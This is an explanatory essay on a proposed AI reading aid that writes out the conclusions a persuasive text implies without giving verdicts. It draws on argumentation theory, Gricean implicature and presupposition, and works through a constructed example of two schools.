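# Training language models to state implied conclusions and rhetorical steering without giving verdicts

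## The proposal and the argument for it

A non-verdict aid is a proposed AI reading tool that writes out the conclusion a persuasive text implies and points to the wording that steers the reader toward it. It gives no verdict on whether the text is true, well argued or honest. The text may be a newspaper column, a campaign leaflet or a reply from another AI system. The idea draws on argumentation theory, where interest in unstated premises goes back to Aristotle, and on recent attempts to use language models for critical reading.

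Take a constructed example. A parent asks an AI assistant about two primary schools, Northfield and Eastgate, and gets this reply:

> Most parents in your area choose Northfield. Eastgate has had three head teachers in five years. You want a stable start for your daughter.

The reply never advises the parent to choose Northfield. It uses the words "choose Northfield" only to report what other parents do. Yet a parent who reads the three sentences together will probably take them as a recommendation. The following comparison assumes that both claims about the schools are accurate and shows what three different aids might write about the reply.

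| Aid | Constructed comment on the reply |
|---|---|
| Fact-check | "Accurate. Admissions figures show that most local families choose Northfield, and Eastgate has had three head teachers in the past five years." |
| Fallacy label | "Appeal to popularity. The number of parents who choose a school does not show that it is the better school." |
| Non-verdict note | "This reply points you towards Northfield without an explicit recommendation. To follow it there, you would have to accept that fewer changes of head teacher make for a more stable start, and that Northfield has had fewer than Eastgate. You have Eastgate's staffing record here but not Northfield's." |

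The fact-check finds no errors in the reply, but it doesn't cover the recommendation because the reply never states it. The fallacy label identifies a real weakness, but it also counts against the whole reply, even though the neighbours' choices are some evidence about a school. The non-verdict note neither recommends Northfield nor advises against it. After reading it, a parent can ask how many head teachers Northfield has had, or decide that head teachers matter less than the length of the walk.

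Software that checks facts and labels fallacies already exists. In *Announcing RoastMyPost*, Gooen (2025) introduced an application that runs narrow language-model checks on blog posts and research documents, including a "Fact Check" and a "Fallacy Check".

### Terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines the *premises* of an argument as the parts that offer support and the *conclusion* as the part they support. The strongest form of support is *entailment*, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The three sentences of the school reply do not entail that the parent should choose Northfield, because they could all be true even if Eastgate were the better choice.

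An *enthymeme* is an argument with at least one premise, or its conclusion, left unstated. The school reply lacks its conclusion and several premises. Someone who wanted to write the argument out in full might supply these:

- Of two schools, the one with fewer changes of head teacher gives a child the more stable start.
- Northfield has had fewer changes of head teacher than Eastgate.
- A parent who wants a stable start should choose whichever of the two schools gives the more stable one.

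With the parent's wish for a stable start added, the premises entail that this parent should choose Northfield. A written-out version like this is a *reconstruction*, and the next section discusses its logic. The reply gives no figure for Northfield, so the stated fact about Eastgate makes the second premise plausible but doesn't establish it. The opening sentence, about what most parents choose, is not part of this reconstruction and would need an unstated premise of its own to support the conclusion.

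An *implied conclusion* is a claim that a text leads its reader to accept but does not state. *Rhetorical steering* is wording, selection, order or framing that moves a reader towards a conclusion by means other than giving reasons for it. The school reply steers by selection because it gives only one school's staffing record. It also steers by order, putting the parent's own wish last, right after the fact that makes Eastgate look like a threat to it.

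Steering is broader than manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that changes someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal, without that person's full awareness or understanding. An assistant might leave out Northfield's record simply because it had no figure for it. Calling the reply manipulative would be a *verdict*, which here means a judgment that a claim is true or false, an argument good or bad, or an author honest or dishonest.

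The aid would run on a large language model, an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as translating or summarising. Developers can adapt such a model after its initial training by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on more data. For this task, the data could be persuasive texts paired with human-written notes about them. Developers can also use *reinforcement learning*, in which they let the model produce outputs, reward the desirable ones and penalise the rest. They might reward a note that correctly states the implied conclusion and penalise one that calls the author a liar.

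### Forethought's "rhetoric highlighting"

A close relative of the proposal is "rhetoric highlighting", one of five tools in *Design Sketches*, which Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published in December 2025. The sketches show how near-term AI could change the way people share information and work out what to trust. Rhetoric highlighting would be a layer over whatever a person reads or writes. It would mark insinuation, emotionally loaded language, selective quoting, buried assumptions, misuse of statistics and similar techniques, using a faint underline for minor cases and a different colour for each type of manipulation. Readers could hover over a highlight for a one-line explanation, click through to the evidence, or hide a whole category. Authors could run the same software on their own drafts to tighten their reasoning. Forethought expects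 the first heavy users to be people such as peer reviewers, legislative staff and journalists, for whom being misled has serious consequences.

Forethought suggests that the software might work in five steps:

1. Break the text into its claims, explicit and implied.
2. Fetch the relevant passages from any works the text cites, along with other background.
3. Run classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to find different types of rhetorical problem.
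4. Analyse the impact and severity of each possible problem.
5. Decide which ones to show, according to their severity, the clarity of the flag and how repetitive the flags would be within one piece.

For the school reply, step 1 would already produce the sentence "you should choose Northfield". Step 2 might find Northfield's staffing record. Step 3 would perhaps classify the reply as insinuation or buried assumptions, step 4 would rate how serious the offence was, and step 5 would determine whether the parent saw a highlight.

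The judging starts at step 3, because the categories are types of fault and the severity score grades them. Forethought openly aims to flag sentences that are "persuasive-but-misleading", and calling a sentence misleading means deciding that it gives a false picture. An aid that gives no verdicts would keep step 1 and drop the fault-finding. It would still have to choose which implied claims to show, and it would need a basis other than severity, such as how much the conclusion depends on the unstated claim.

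Forethought expects most of the benefit of its tools to come from changing how people write and speak, and only a smaller part from helping individual readers. If lies and obfuscation make their authors look bad, fewer people will lie or obfuscate. Dropping the verdicts weakens this deterrent, because an aid that never calls anything misleading can discourage authors only indirectly, when they find it embarrassing to see an implied claim in plain words. The case for the non-verdict aid therefore depends much more on how it helps individual readers.

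Forethought also estimated what an hour of highlighted reading would cost. A person who spends two minutes on a page of 20 sentences reads 600 sentences in an hour. If each sentence takes five calls to a language model, at 1,000 tokens a call (tokens are the word fragments that models process and companies charge for), the hour uses 3 million tokens. At December 2025 prices, that would cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars with more expensive models. Forethought thought 3 million tokens was probably more than necessary, but still concluded that most people could not afford to run such a layer over everything they read. It would make sense for high-stakes texts and for texts with many readers, who could share one analysis.

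An assistant's reply to a parent has only one reader, so the cost can't be shared, but the reply is also very short. On Forethought's assumptions, the three sentences about Northfield and Eastgate would take 15,000 tokens, which would cost anywhere from half a cent to a dollar or more. That seems affordable for a choice of school.

### Other designs close to the proposal

An earlier idea, the "Argument Parser", comes nearer to withholding judgment. It appears in *Hackathon categories*, a list of project ideas that Owen Cotton-Barratt, Raymond Douglas and Ben Goldhaber prepared for a one-day event described in Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*. The tool would translate rhetorically forceful arguments into a "clearer, more neutral" form and lay out their chains of inference and implicit assumptions. It would also present its reading tentatively and mark places where it is unclear whether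 the author assumes something. But according to the entry, a good version would also catch "spurious reasoning", and a great one would fact-check the assumptions. The non-verdict aid is roughly the Argument Parser without those two additions.

Some vendors already advertise tools that point out rhetoric without giving verdicts. The vendor of *DSAIN Clarity Lens*, a browser extension that highlights emotionally loaded wording, says that it "doesn't judge content" and tells customers "You decide what to think." The vendor of *BSDetective*, another extension, says that it "doesn't judge truth or falsehood" and that it shows how persuasion works on the page. These are sales claims, and the name *BSDetective* seems to contradict the vendor's promise. Still, they suggest that sellers expect some readers to want help without a verdict.

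### The argument

The case for a non-verdict aid comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Readers often miss, or do not examine, what a text implies.
2. A language model can state it faithfully.
3. Stating it need not judge it.
4. Readers who see it stated judge the text better.
5. So the aid leaves the reader as judge.

The following sections test these premises. What follows here is only why someone might find them plausible to begin with.

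For premise 1, *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues of Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Some of the slogans implied doubtful claims, such as that the Left would introduce property taxes or open the borders, and voters largely left these unchallenged. When pilot versions stated the same claims outright, people immediately resisted them as implausible. Pastor and Oostdijk also cite the linguist Anne Reboul's explanation that readers have to put an unstated message together themselves, so they come to see it as their own and believe it more readily. A parent who works out "Northfield, then" from an assistant's advice about schools is in much the same position, although such advice is quite different from a campaign slogan.

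Premise 2 requires reconstructions to be *faithful*. A reconstruction is faithful to the degree that it gives what the text conveys, without adding, dropping or improving anything. Optimism about meeting this standard comes largely from experience with prompting. According to *Hackathon categories*, a person can get "pretty far" with the basic analysis by pasting a text into a powerful model with suitable instructions. This is the impression of someone who builds such tools, and it doesn't show how often the model supplies a premise that the author never relied on.

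Pastor and Oostdijk's annotation project gives premise 3 some support. They asked annotators to find enthymemes in 1,482 tweets about immigration and COVID-19 and to write out the missing parts. In one tweet, the writer tells an official who mandated a "useless" vaccine to go to jail. The missing premise is that imposing such a mandate is morally wrong. An annotator can write that down without having any view on vaccine mandates. Pastor and Oostdijk wanted annotators to record the author's pattern of reasoning without diagnosing a fallacy. The main objection to premise 3 is that a note to a reader may not be neutral in the same way, because the mere choice of what to point out may work as a criticism.

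The slogans also give premise 4 some support, since voters pushed back once the claim was stated openly. But the premise requires readers to become more accurate, not just more suspicious. If the Left really had planned a property tax, the voters who took the hint would have been right and those who resisted the plain statement would have been wrong.

The conclusion, that the reader remains the judge, can mean two things. On a thin reading, it means only that nobody else delivers a verdict. Agustin (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Guardrails in AI Reading Assistants*, uses a richer reading, in which the user also remains the primary interpreter of the text. Agustin built TextWalk, a prototype "co-reader" meant to keep the user in that role, and is concerned with "interpretive displacement", in which the work of making meaning passes from reader to system. A reading assistant can be accurate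 and safe and still take over that work. A note that gives no verdict may still do some of this, because it finds the implied conclusion for the reader.

The argument also leaves two premises unstated. Premise 3 establishes only that an aid *could* state an implied conclusion without judging it, so reaching (5) requires assuming that a real aid would consistently do so in use. It also requires assuming that a reader who gets no verdict, and who judges better with the note than without it, still judges for themselves. The first four premises would hold for someone who relied on the note for every text and never looked for implied conclusions it had missed, but that person might not be judging for themselves.

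## Unstated premises and conclusions in arguments

Aristotle thought that speakers leave premises out because their hearers can supply them. To show that a man named Doreius had won a contest with a crown as its prize, an orator needed to say only that he had won at the Olympics, since everybody knew that Olympic victors received crowns. Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, traces this explanation through to modern logic textbooks. The explanation works when every hearer would supply the same premise, but it is harder to apply to the advice about Northfield and Eastgate. One parent may settle on Northfield because of a belief about head teachers and another because they trust the neighbours, so an aid that writes out the missing premise needs some basis for choosing between these premises.

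### A formal definition

Pastor and Oostdijk offer a definition that makes part of the job mechanical. Write *P* for the premises that a text states and *c* for its conclusion. The argument is an enthymeme if *P* does not entail *c*, in symbols *P* ⊬ *c*. To reconstruct it, an annotator can add:

- implicit premises, which form a set called Δ_P
- a conditional (an "if … then …" sentence) taken from an argumentation scheme, which goes into a separate set, Δ_R
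- an implicit conclusion, if the text doesn't state one.

With *c′* for the conclusion, whether stated or supplied, the reconstruction is complete when all the premises together entail it:

*P* ∪ Δ_P ∪ Δ_R ⊢ *c′*

An *argumentation scheme* is a named pattern of everyday reasoning, such as argument from authority, that usually holds but can be defeated. The philosopher Douglas Walton developed the most influential catalogue of these schemes. Each scheme has slots that annotators fill with claims from the text or with premises they supply, and the filled-in scheme becomes the conditional.

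One of Pastor and Oostdijk's worked examples is a tweet in favour of a British government policy. It opens by arguing that preventing deaths on dangerous, illegal journeys means stopping the trade in people that causes them. It then continues: "Our New Plan for Immigration will save lives and target people smugglers." The tweet never asks anyone to support the plan. Pastor and Oostdijk fit it to a scheme called Argument from Goal, in which a desirable goal and an action that achieves it are reasons to support the action. Their reconstruction has four lines:

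1. Stopping people smugglers is desirable. (stated)
2. The New Plan for Immigration will stop people smugglers. (stated)
3. If 1 and 2 are true, we should support the New Plan for Immigration. (supplied from the scheme)
4. We should support the New Plan for Immigration. (supplied conclusion)

Lines 1 to 3 entail line 4, so the reconstruction is complete. But line 2 overstates the tweet, which promises only to "target" smugglers, and a plan can target smugglers without stopping any. A closer version would keep "target" and add an implicit premise that targeting the smugglers will stop them, which is probably the claim a doubtful reader would most want to see. The entailment test can't detect this error, because the argument is just as complete with the stronger wording. Pastor and Oostdijk accept that a reconstruction that passes "may still misread the text".

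The same scheme fits the school reply. The goal is a stable start and the action is choosing Northfield. The reply states the goal but not that Northfield would achieve it. An annotator could fill the empty slot with "Northfield will give your daughter the more stable start", and the reconstruction would pass the test. But the argument would then make no use of Eastgate's three head teachers, which are the main evidence in the reply. *Unstated Premises* (Burke, 1985) calls the requirement that stated premises keep their role "preservation". To meet it, the annotator replaces one premise in the previous section's reconstruction, that Northfield has had fewer changes of head teacher than Eastgate, with the premise that Northfield has had fewer than three head teachers in five years. The argument then needs the stated fact about Eastgate's three to show that Northfield is more stable. The premise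 that a parent who wants a stable start should choose the school that gives it serves as the scheme's conditional.

Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators could not have recorded this argument even if it had been about immigration. Their guidelines allow one implicit proposition per text, plus any commonsense premises the argument needs. The implied conclusion is already that one proposition, and Northfield's record is not a commonsense premise because it is a particular fact about one school. The limit keeps annotators from inventing whole arguments, but an aid that adopted it would have nothing to show the parent about this reply.

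### The trivial conditional

Adding a premise of the form "if [the stated premises], then [the conclusion]" makes any argument valid. The school reply entails its conclusion with this added premise: "If most parents in your area choose Northfield, Eastgate has had three head teachers in five years and you want a stable start for your daughter, then you should choose Northfield." The same method makes "The moon is full, so you should choose Northfield" valid. Validity therefore cannot distinguish a faithful reconstruction from an empty one. Pastor and Oostdijk concede that their entailment requirement is "nearly vacuous" on its own, and they use it only to check that no step is missing.

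Burke shows that choosing the most plausible premise that makes an argument valid leads an analyst back to the trivial conditional, "if *P*, then *c*". Let *Q* be any premise that makes the argument valid, so that *P* and *Q* together entail *c*. Then *Q* by itself entails the trivial conditional. A claim can't be more likely to be true than something it entails, so *Q* can't be more plausible than the trivial conditional, at least once the analyst has noticed the entailment. An aid built to supply the most plausible premise that completes the argument would have no reason to write anything else.

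The philosopher Trudy Govier would ban the trivial conditional from reconstructions. Govier argues in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that this conditional is no easier to assess than the original step from premises to conclusion, so the analyst gains nothing by writing it down. Govier also draws on a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts A, B and "if A and B, then Z" but won't accept Z. The tortoise first wants Achilles to write down that if all three are true, then Z is true. Achilles does so, and the tortoise asks for another conditional that covers the new one as well, which can go on forever. At some point a reasoner has to move from premises to a conclusion by following a rule, without adding the rule as another premise.

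Spelling out every other unstated premise is also an impractical way to avoid the trivial conditional. Govier tried this on a short passage by Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield. They argue that we should be suspicious when it seems obvious that fire is not a substance, because the chemist Lavoisier helped create the common sense that makes it seem so. After adding five premises, Govier still wasn't sure the argument was valid, and described a reconstruction with seven or more as a "monster". If an aid spelled out the premises of a newspaper column this fully, its note could be longer than the column, and readers would not want that.

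### How far schemes narrow the choice

Schemes help most when they have a slot that the text leaves empty. In another of Pastor and Oostdijk's tweets, the writer cites a statement by Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response to the pandemic, to conclude that nobody had proved that COVID-19 vaccines prevent infection. The trivial conditional would be "if Birx says it, it is so". The scheme for this argument, Argument from Position to Know, has a slot for the claim that the speaker is in a position to know about the subject. Filling it gives the premise "Birx is in a position to know about vaccines", which a reader can look into.

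The scheme adds much less in the immigration tweet. The stated premises already fill both of its slots, so line 3 of the reconstruction just joins them and attaches the conclusion, as the trivial conditional does. Line 3 differs from that conditional in belonging to a recognised family of arguments about goals. Pastor and Oostdijk try to enforce this difference in their guidelines by rejecting any conditional that restates the step without a general claim behind it, but the annotator still has to decide when a generalisation has enough content.

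The catalogue is also large. Gerlofs (2010), in *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?*, counts 60 schemes in a compendium by Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, or about a hundred with their subtypes. More than one scheme may fit the same text. When Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators read a tweet that praised Britain's National Crime Agency for its work against smuggling gangs, one used Argument from Goal, another gave a different reconstruction that Pastor and Oostdijk judged equally adequate, and a third saw no enthymeme. The school reply could likewise be an argument from popular practice. Its missing premise would then be that local parents' choices are a good guide to schools, and would not mention head teachers. The list of schemes does not settle which argument the reply makes, or whether it makes both.

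The philosopher Christoph Lumer argues that many of Walton's schemes are fallacious if the aim of argument is to reach true beliefs. This would be a serious problem for a tool that treated matching a scheme as a sign of a good argument, but it matters less for a tool that describes the arguments in a text, since many texts contain fallacious arguments.

### Rival standards for what to supply

Philosophers have proposed several other ways to choose. In 1982 Robert Ennis, who worked on critical thinking, distinguished between *used* and *needed* assumptions. A used assumption, in the definition that Burke quotes, is an unstated reason that the person relied on, consciously or not. A needed assumption is one that the argument requires to be good. Ennis treated claims about used assumptions as hypotheses that explain why someone argued in a particular way, so evidence about the person can count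 for or against them. An aid could look at a newspaper columnist's earlier columns, for example. There may be no similar evidence for the assistant that wrote the school reply, and it is hard to say what it would mean for such a system to have relied on an unstated reason.

The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst avoided asking what the speaker had in mind. In a 1983 article that Burke also quotes, they wrote that the test must be what the speaker "can be held to by the listener". Burke objected that an analyst normally wants either the argument the speaker intended or the strongest one available, and that this test identifies neither. The test does have an advantage for machine-written text, because a parent can ask what the school reply commits its source to without a theory of what happened inside the system.

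Van Eemeren and Grootendorst later distinguished two ways of writing the missing premise. Gerlofs discusses their example, "Angie is nosy, since she is a real woman." The *logical minimum* is "If Angie is a real woman, then Angie is nosy", which is the trivial conditional again. They rejected it because anyone who offers the argument plainly thinks the conclusion follows, so stating the conditional adds nothing. They preferred the *pragmatic optimum*, "Real women are nosy", from which a reader can see what the remark depends on.

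Gerlofs would keep both the general claim and the specific one, using the first to support the second. Suppose Tony argues that Max can fly because bats can fly, and Bob answers that Max's wings are torn. If "Bats can fly" is the missing link, Bob seems forced to deny it. If it only supports the link "If Max is a bat, Max can fly", Bob can reject the link and still believe that bats fly. A parent might likewise agree that fewer head teachers generally make for a more stable school but doubt that this holds for Eastgate, perhaps because its newest head had already been the deputy there for ten years. If a note uses "always" where the text needs only "usually", the parent can't accept the general claim while doubting the specific one.

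Hitchcock goes further and denies that a premise is usually missing. In samples Hitchcock collected, the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of arguments from scholarly books and 7.7% of arguments from callers to radio shows. On the traditional view, all the others have missing premises. Yet people reason the same way when they are alone, with no audience to fill the gaps and no sense of having left anything out. Introspection isn't decisive here, because people may well rely on beliefs they don't notice. Still, it is odd to insist that someone who thinks "Today is Monday, so tomorrow is Tuesday" has omitted a premise.

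Hitchcock argues instead that a conclusion can follow without following logically, as long as the argument fits a general pattern that would also hold in other cases. To find the pattern, the analyst takes the trivial conditional and replaces repeated terms with variables. The analyst has to judge how many terms to replace and how widely to generalise. For example, someone might argue that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. If the analyst generalises over everything, the argument depends on the claim that anything no more dangerous than another thing should have the same legal status. A critic could then object that driving is no more dangerous than cycling and yet should require a licence. Hitchcock thinks it fairer to generalise only over recreational drugs.

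Under Hitchcock's method, replacing the names of the schools in the school reply produces the pattern "If most parents in an area choose school *x*, school *y* has had three head teachers in five years and a parent wants a stable start, then that parent should choose *x*." Unexpectedly, Northfield's staffing record does not appear in it, though the record still matters because a popular school with five recent head teachers would be a counterexample. On Hitchcock's view, then, the reply did not leave out a premise about Northfield, and a note that began "The author assumes" would be wrong.

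The constructed note in the previous section avoided that phrase and told the parent what they "would have to accept". This is still too strong, because a parent who trusts the neighbours can follow the reply to Northfield without believing anything about head teachers. Ennis and Stephen Norris held that no unstated assumption is logically necessary for an argument. Plumer disagrees in *Necessary Assumptions* (1999) and proposes criteria for finding the necessary ones. Candidates already have to identify such assumptions in exams such as the LSAT, the American law school admission test. An aid can avoid taking a side in this dispute by writing "One way to get there is to accept that …".

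*The three bases for the enthymeme* (Walton, 2008) presents a dialogical theory, which treats an argument as part of an exchange between people. Walton looks for the missing statement in argumentation schemes, in what the arguer has already accepted during the exchange, and in knowledge that both sides share. In the school reply, a scheme supplies the step from goal to action, and shared knowledge supplies the link between head teachers and stability. Neither supplies Northfield's record, nor does anything the assistant wrote earlier. This usefully separates what a reader can fairly read into the reply from what the reply needed to provide.

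Paglieri and Woods (2011), in *Enthymematic parsimony*, argue that people interpret an enthymeme to get valuable information for reasonable effort, not to be kind to the speaker. Paglieri (2007), in *No More Charity, Please! Enthymematic Parsimony and the Pitfall of Benevolence*, had similarly explained the speaker's omissions as a rational way to save scarce resources. Parsimony suggests that notes should leave out a premise when reading it would take more effort than it is worth. In the school example, the premise about Northfield's record is worth including because the parent can check it with a phone call. The scheme's conditional can be left out because few parents need to be told that they should choose what they want. However, writers can exploit readers' wish to save effort, and the premise that a hurried reader skips may be the one the writer wanted them to skip. Macagno and Damele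 (2013), in *The Dialogical Force of Implicit Premises*, examine how speakers use unexpressed premises strategically.

Missing conclusions are in one respect easier to supply than missing premises. Govier points out that people are committed to whatever their beliefs entail, but not to every claim that would entail their beliefs. An advertiser who says that bigger burgers are better and that Burger King's burgers are bigger is committed to the claim that Burger King's burgers are better. But this only helps when the stated premises entail the conclusion. The conclusions about the immigration plan and Northfield both needed extra premises, so supplying them takes more judgment. This may partly explain why Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators disagreed more about missing conclusions than about missing premises.

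### Charity and the straw man

When several reconstructions remain possible, many philosophers apply the *principle of charity* and choose the one that makes the argument better. Paglieri and Woods (2010), in *Enthymemes*, say it is widely held that a reconstruction must improve on the original in some respect. Govier accepts a modest version of charity but warns against a strong one, now called "steelmanning". A clear, convincing reconstruction may not be what the author argued, because other people sometimes reason in ways that strike us as strange or wrong.

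An uncharitable reconstruction can create a *straw man*, a distorted version of an argument that is easier to attack than the real one. Even a bad argument can be distorted this way. In 1970 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that nobody would be shocked by a policy of sterilising women after their twentieth child, so the limit could be lowered until it controlled the population. Govier thinks this inference is plainly mistaken. A critic could fill the gap with the premise that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a less extreme but socially significant one. But Hardin never wrote that, and Govier thinks it may be unfair to attribute to him a claim so much easier to refute than his original inference.

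Authors disagree about charity partly because they reconstruct arguments for different purposes. Burke wants to know whether the stated premises could support a good argument for the conclusion, so a generous reading is part of the task. Burke recommends naming an unstated premise only when the analyst accepts it, apart from the harmless trivial conditional. An aid that gives no verdicts could not follow that policy, because showing a premise would then signal that the aid accepts it. Paglieri and Woods want to explain how hearers interpret what they hear, and they reject some versions of charity but keep others that fit with parsimony.

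Theorists disagree more deeply about what a false premise proves. The textbook author Stephen Thomas held that an argument is unsound if every reasonable way of completing it requires a false premise. Govier replies that this follows only if the arguer was attempting a deductively valid argument. Otherwise, the false premise is the analyst's addition. On Govier's view, a parent who learns that Northfield has had four head teachers has ruled out one way of reaching the reply's conclusion but has not yet shown that the reply contained an error.

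The two faults would look different in a reader's aid. Suppose the aid looks up Northfield's record, finds a single head teacher in five years, and writes, "This reply relies on the fact that Northfield has had only one head teacher in that time." The parent now sees a respectable argument that the assistant never made. An uncharitable aid might instead write, "This reply assumes that the most popular school is always the best," even though nothing in the reply implies "always".

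The charitable repair is probably worse. It hides the gap that the parent needed to see, and the parent has no reason to look again because everything in the note is true and the argument holds together. A parent can at least catch the straw man by searching the reply for "always". This is an untested guess about how people read, and it assumes a reader with some patience and no grudge. Someone who already dislikes the author may welcome the straw man and never check it. The straw man then harms the author, who has no chance to object.

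An aid can reduce both risks by leaving the gap open. Burke notes that one can always evaluate an argument without supplying its missing premises. For example, an aid that says "You have Eastgate's staffing record here but not Northfield's" identifies what is missing without inventing a premise for the reply or improving on it. But this policy is not neutral either. Govier observes that analysts who readily supply conclusions but rarely supply premises will find fallacies everywhere, while those with the opposite habit will find few. An aid that states every implied conclusion and leaves every gap open is like the first group, and could make ordinary, reasonable writing look badly argued.

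## Conclusions conveyed without being argued for

Most parents would immediately take the school reply to mean that Northfield is the more stable school, without writing out premises. People understand most hints this way. The philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to study such hints systematically, and he coined the term *implicature* for something a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she answers, "I have to work." Alan can tell that Barb will miss the party, even though her sentence doesn't mean that.

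### How a hearer works out an implicature

Grice's explanation begins with the *cooperative principle*, the rule that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. Four maxims fill in the details:

- Quality: make your contribution true, and don't convey what you believe to be false or unjustified.
- Quantity: be as informative as the conversation requires.
- Relation: be relevant.
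- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice thought that people generally follow these rules and expect others to. A hearer can therefore ask what the speaker must believe for a remark to count as cooperative. For the school reply, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The assistant has told the parent that Eastgate has had three head teachers in five years.
2. The parent asked about two schools in order to choose one, and has no reason to think that the assistant isn't trying to help.
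3. Eastgate's record helps with the choice only if Northfield's is different, and the closing remark about a stable start suggests that Northfield's is better. So the assistant must take Northfield to be more stable.
4. The assistant could expect the parent to see this, and did nothing to prevent it, such as adding "I have no figures for Northfield."
5. So the assistant has implied that Northfield is more stable.

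This treats the assistant as a speaker with beliefs and expectations. Whether or not it has them, a parent will reach the same conclusion by reading the reply as if a helpful person had written it.

A speaker can *cancel* an implicature without self-contradiction. After writing "Eastgate has had three head teachers in five years," the assistant could have added "though Northfield has had four." Context can also cancel an implicature. If the parent had asked only what had been happening at Eastgate, the statement about Eastgate's head teachers would have implied nothing about Northfield, even without the added clause.

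The implicatures in Barb's answer and in the school reply are *particularized*, meaning they depend on the conversation. If Alan had asked what Barb was doing today, "I have to work" would have conveyed nothing about the party. A *generalized* implicature normally comes with a particular form of words. "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do, although a speaker can still add "Indeed, all do." A *conventional* implicature comes from the meaning of a word or construction, and the speaker can't cancel it after asserting the sentence. "The queen is English and therefore brave" conveys, through "therefore", that being brave follows from being English. An aid might find many conventional implicatures by searching for words like "therefore" and "even". To find the implicature about Northfield, it would also need the parent's question.

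The derivation for Northfield is weaker than it looks. Grice's account requires that the implied belief be the only one that would make the remark cooperative, and critics point out that several beliefs usually would. The assistant may simply have had Eastgate's figures and passed them on. In a similar case that Grice analysed, someone asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France," which implies that the speaker doesn't know which town. A parent could likewise take the silence about Northfield to mean that the assistant doesn't know its record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general weakness, because Gricean derivations seem convincing largely when people already know which conclusion hearers draw. An aid therefore can't derive implied conclusions from the maxims alone, and needs evidence about *reader uptake*, the conclusions that actual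 readers take from a text.

Persuasive writing raises a further difficulty because persuaders and their audiences often have different goals. Suppose a man is on trial for robbing a bank. The prosecutor asks if he went there that day, and he answers only that he was taking his mother to hospital. The jury understands this as a denial, even if nobody in the courtroom presumes he is being cooperative.

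### Presupposition

Suppose the assistant had written, "Eastgate has stopped losing its head teachers." This sentence presupposes that Eastgate used to lose them. A *presupposition* is something a sentence treats as already shared, and the word or construction that introduces it, here "stopped", is its *trigger*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a standard test, which is to deny the sentence and check what it still implies. "Eastgate hasn't stopped losing its head teachers" still implies the earlier losses, and so does the question "Has Eastgate stopped losing its head teachers?" Neither implies that Eastgate is no longer losing them, which is an ordinary entailment of the original.

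The philosopher P. F. Strawson, following Gottlob Frege, explained this in terms of truth values. One sentence presupposes another if the second must be true for the first to be either true or false. On this view, "The King of France is bald" is neither true nor false, because France has no king. Bertrand Russell had treated the sentence as false. Denying a sentence swaps true for false and false for true, so the denial presupposes the same things as the original.

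Robert Stalnaker later argued that presuppositions belong to speakers more than to sentences. Speakers rely on a *common ground*, the information that participants take as shared. Someone who denies that Eastgate has stopped losing head teachers rejects the speaker's new claim without disputing that the school was losing them. To challenge that presupposition, a parent has to interrupt and ask, "Wait, was Eastgate losing head teachers?" A parent who had never heard of any losses may accept that they happened and read on, which linguists call *accommodation*.

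The speaker can't easily withdraw the presupposition either. "Eastgate has stopped losing its head teachers, but it never lost any" sounds wrong. The encyclopedia's entry on implicature counts "stop" and "again" as sources of conventional implicature, while the entry on presupposition counts "stop" as a presupposition trigger. An aid can work with either classification, because a note can point to the word that brings in the claim.

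Triggers are so common that an aid could not report them all, and readers don't need a note that "I have written to every headmaster in Rochdale" presupposes that Rochdale has headmasters. Linguists who study political speech have a narrower category of questionable presuppositions. *Politicians vs ChatGPT* (Garassino, Masia and colleagues, 2024), following the linguist Edoardo Lombardi Vallauri, distinguishes these from presuppositions that are "bona fide true". Its examples come from IMPAQTS, a collection of Italian political speeches. One politician spoke of "the absence of international tourism", which the 2020 lockdowns had made a plain fact. Another spoke of "the lack of freedom in Italy", which Garassino and colleagues consider more of a slogan than a fact.

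The two phrases have the same grammar, so the annotator can only tell them apart by judging whether Italians are free, or at least whether the matter is open to dispute. If a non-verdict aid used this category to choose what to show, it would be passing judgment on the text. It could instead use a second classification from the same research, which sorts presuppositions by what the speaker uses them for: criticising opponents, praising the speaker's own side, praising others or taking a stance. When Giorgia Meloni promised to "demolish the Euromonster", she presupposed that there was one and criticised European policy. An aid can tell the reader this without taking a position on Europe.

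### Deniability

A speaker who could have cancelled an implicature can also disown it later. If Northfield turns out to have had four head teachers, the assistant's developer can point out that the reply never mentioned Northfield's staff. The psychologist Steven Pinker explains hinted bribes in a similar way. A corrupt police officer will take the hint, while an honest one won't have enough evidence to prove that the driver offered a bribe.

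The philosopher Camp argues in *Just saying, just kidding* that this protection has limits, because others can hold speakers to an unstated message if the only reasonable interpretations of their words involve a commitment to it. By that standard, the reply probably commits the assistant to favouring Northfield, since it is hard to see another purpose for the three sentences together. The assistant can more easily disown the claim about Northfield's staffing, because it may have had figures for only one school. The note "This reply claims that Northfield has had fewer head teachers" would therefore attribute too much to the reply.

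Schlombs (2021), in *Is Speaker-Meaning without Common Ground Uptake Possible?*, discusses an explanation of deniability, drawing on Camp's work, in which the speaker means the insinuated claim but the claim never enters the common ground. Schlombs finds this puzzling because the speaker has to want the audience to believe the claim but also want to keep it out of what they openly share. If the explanation is right, a note that spells out an insinuation describes the text and also puts the claim where the reader can openly question it.

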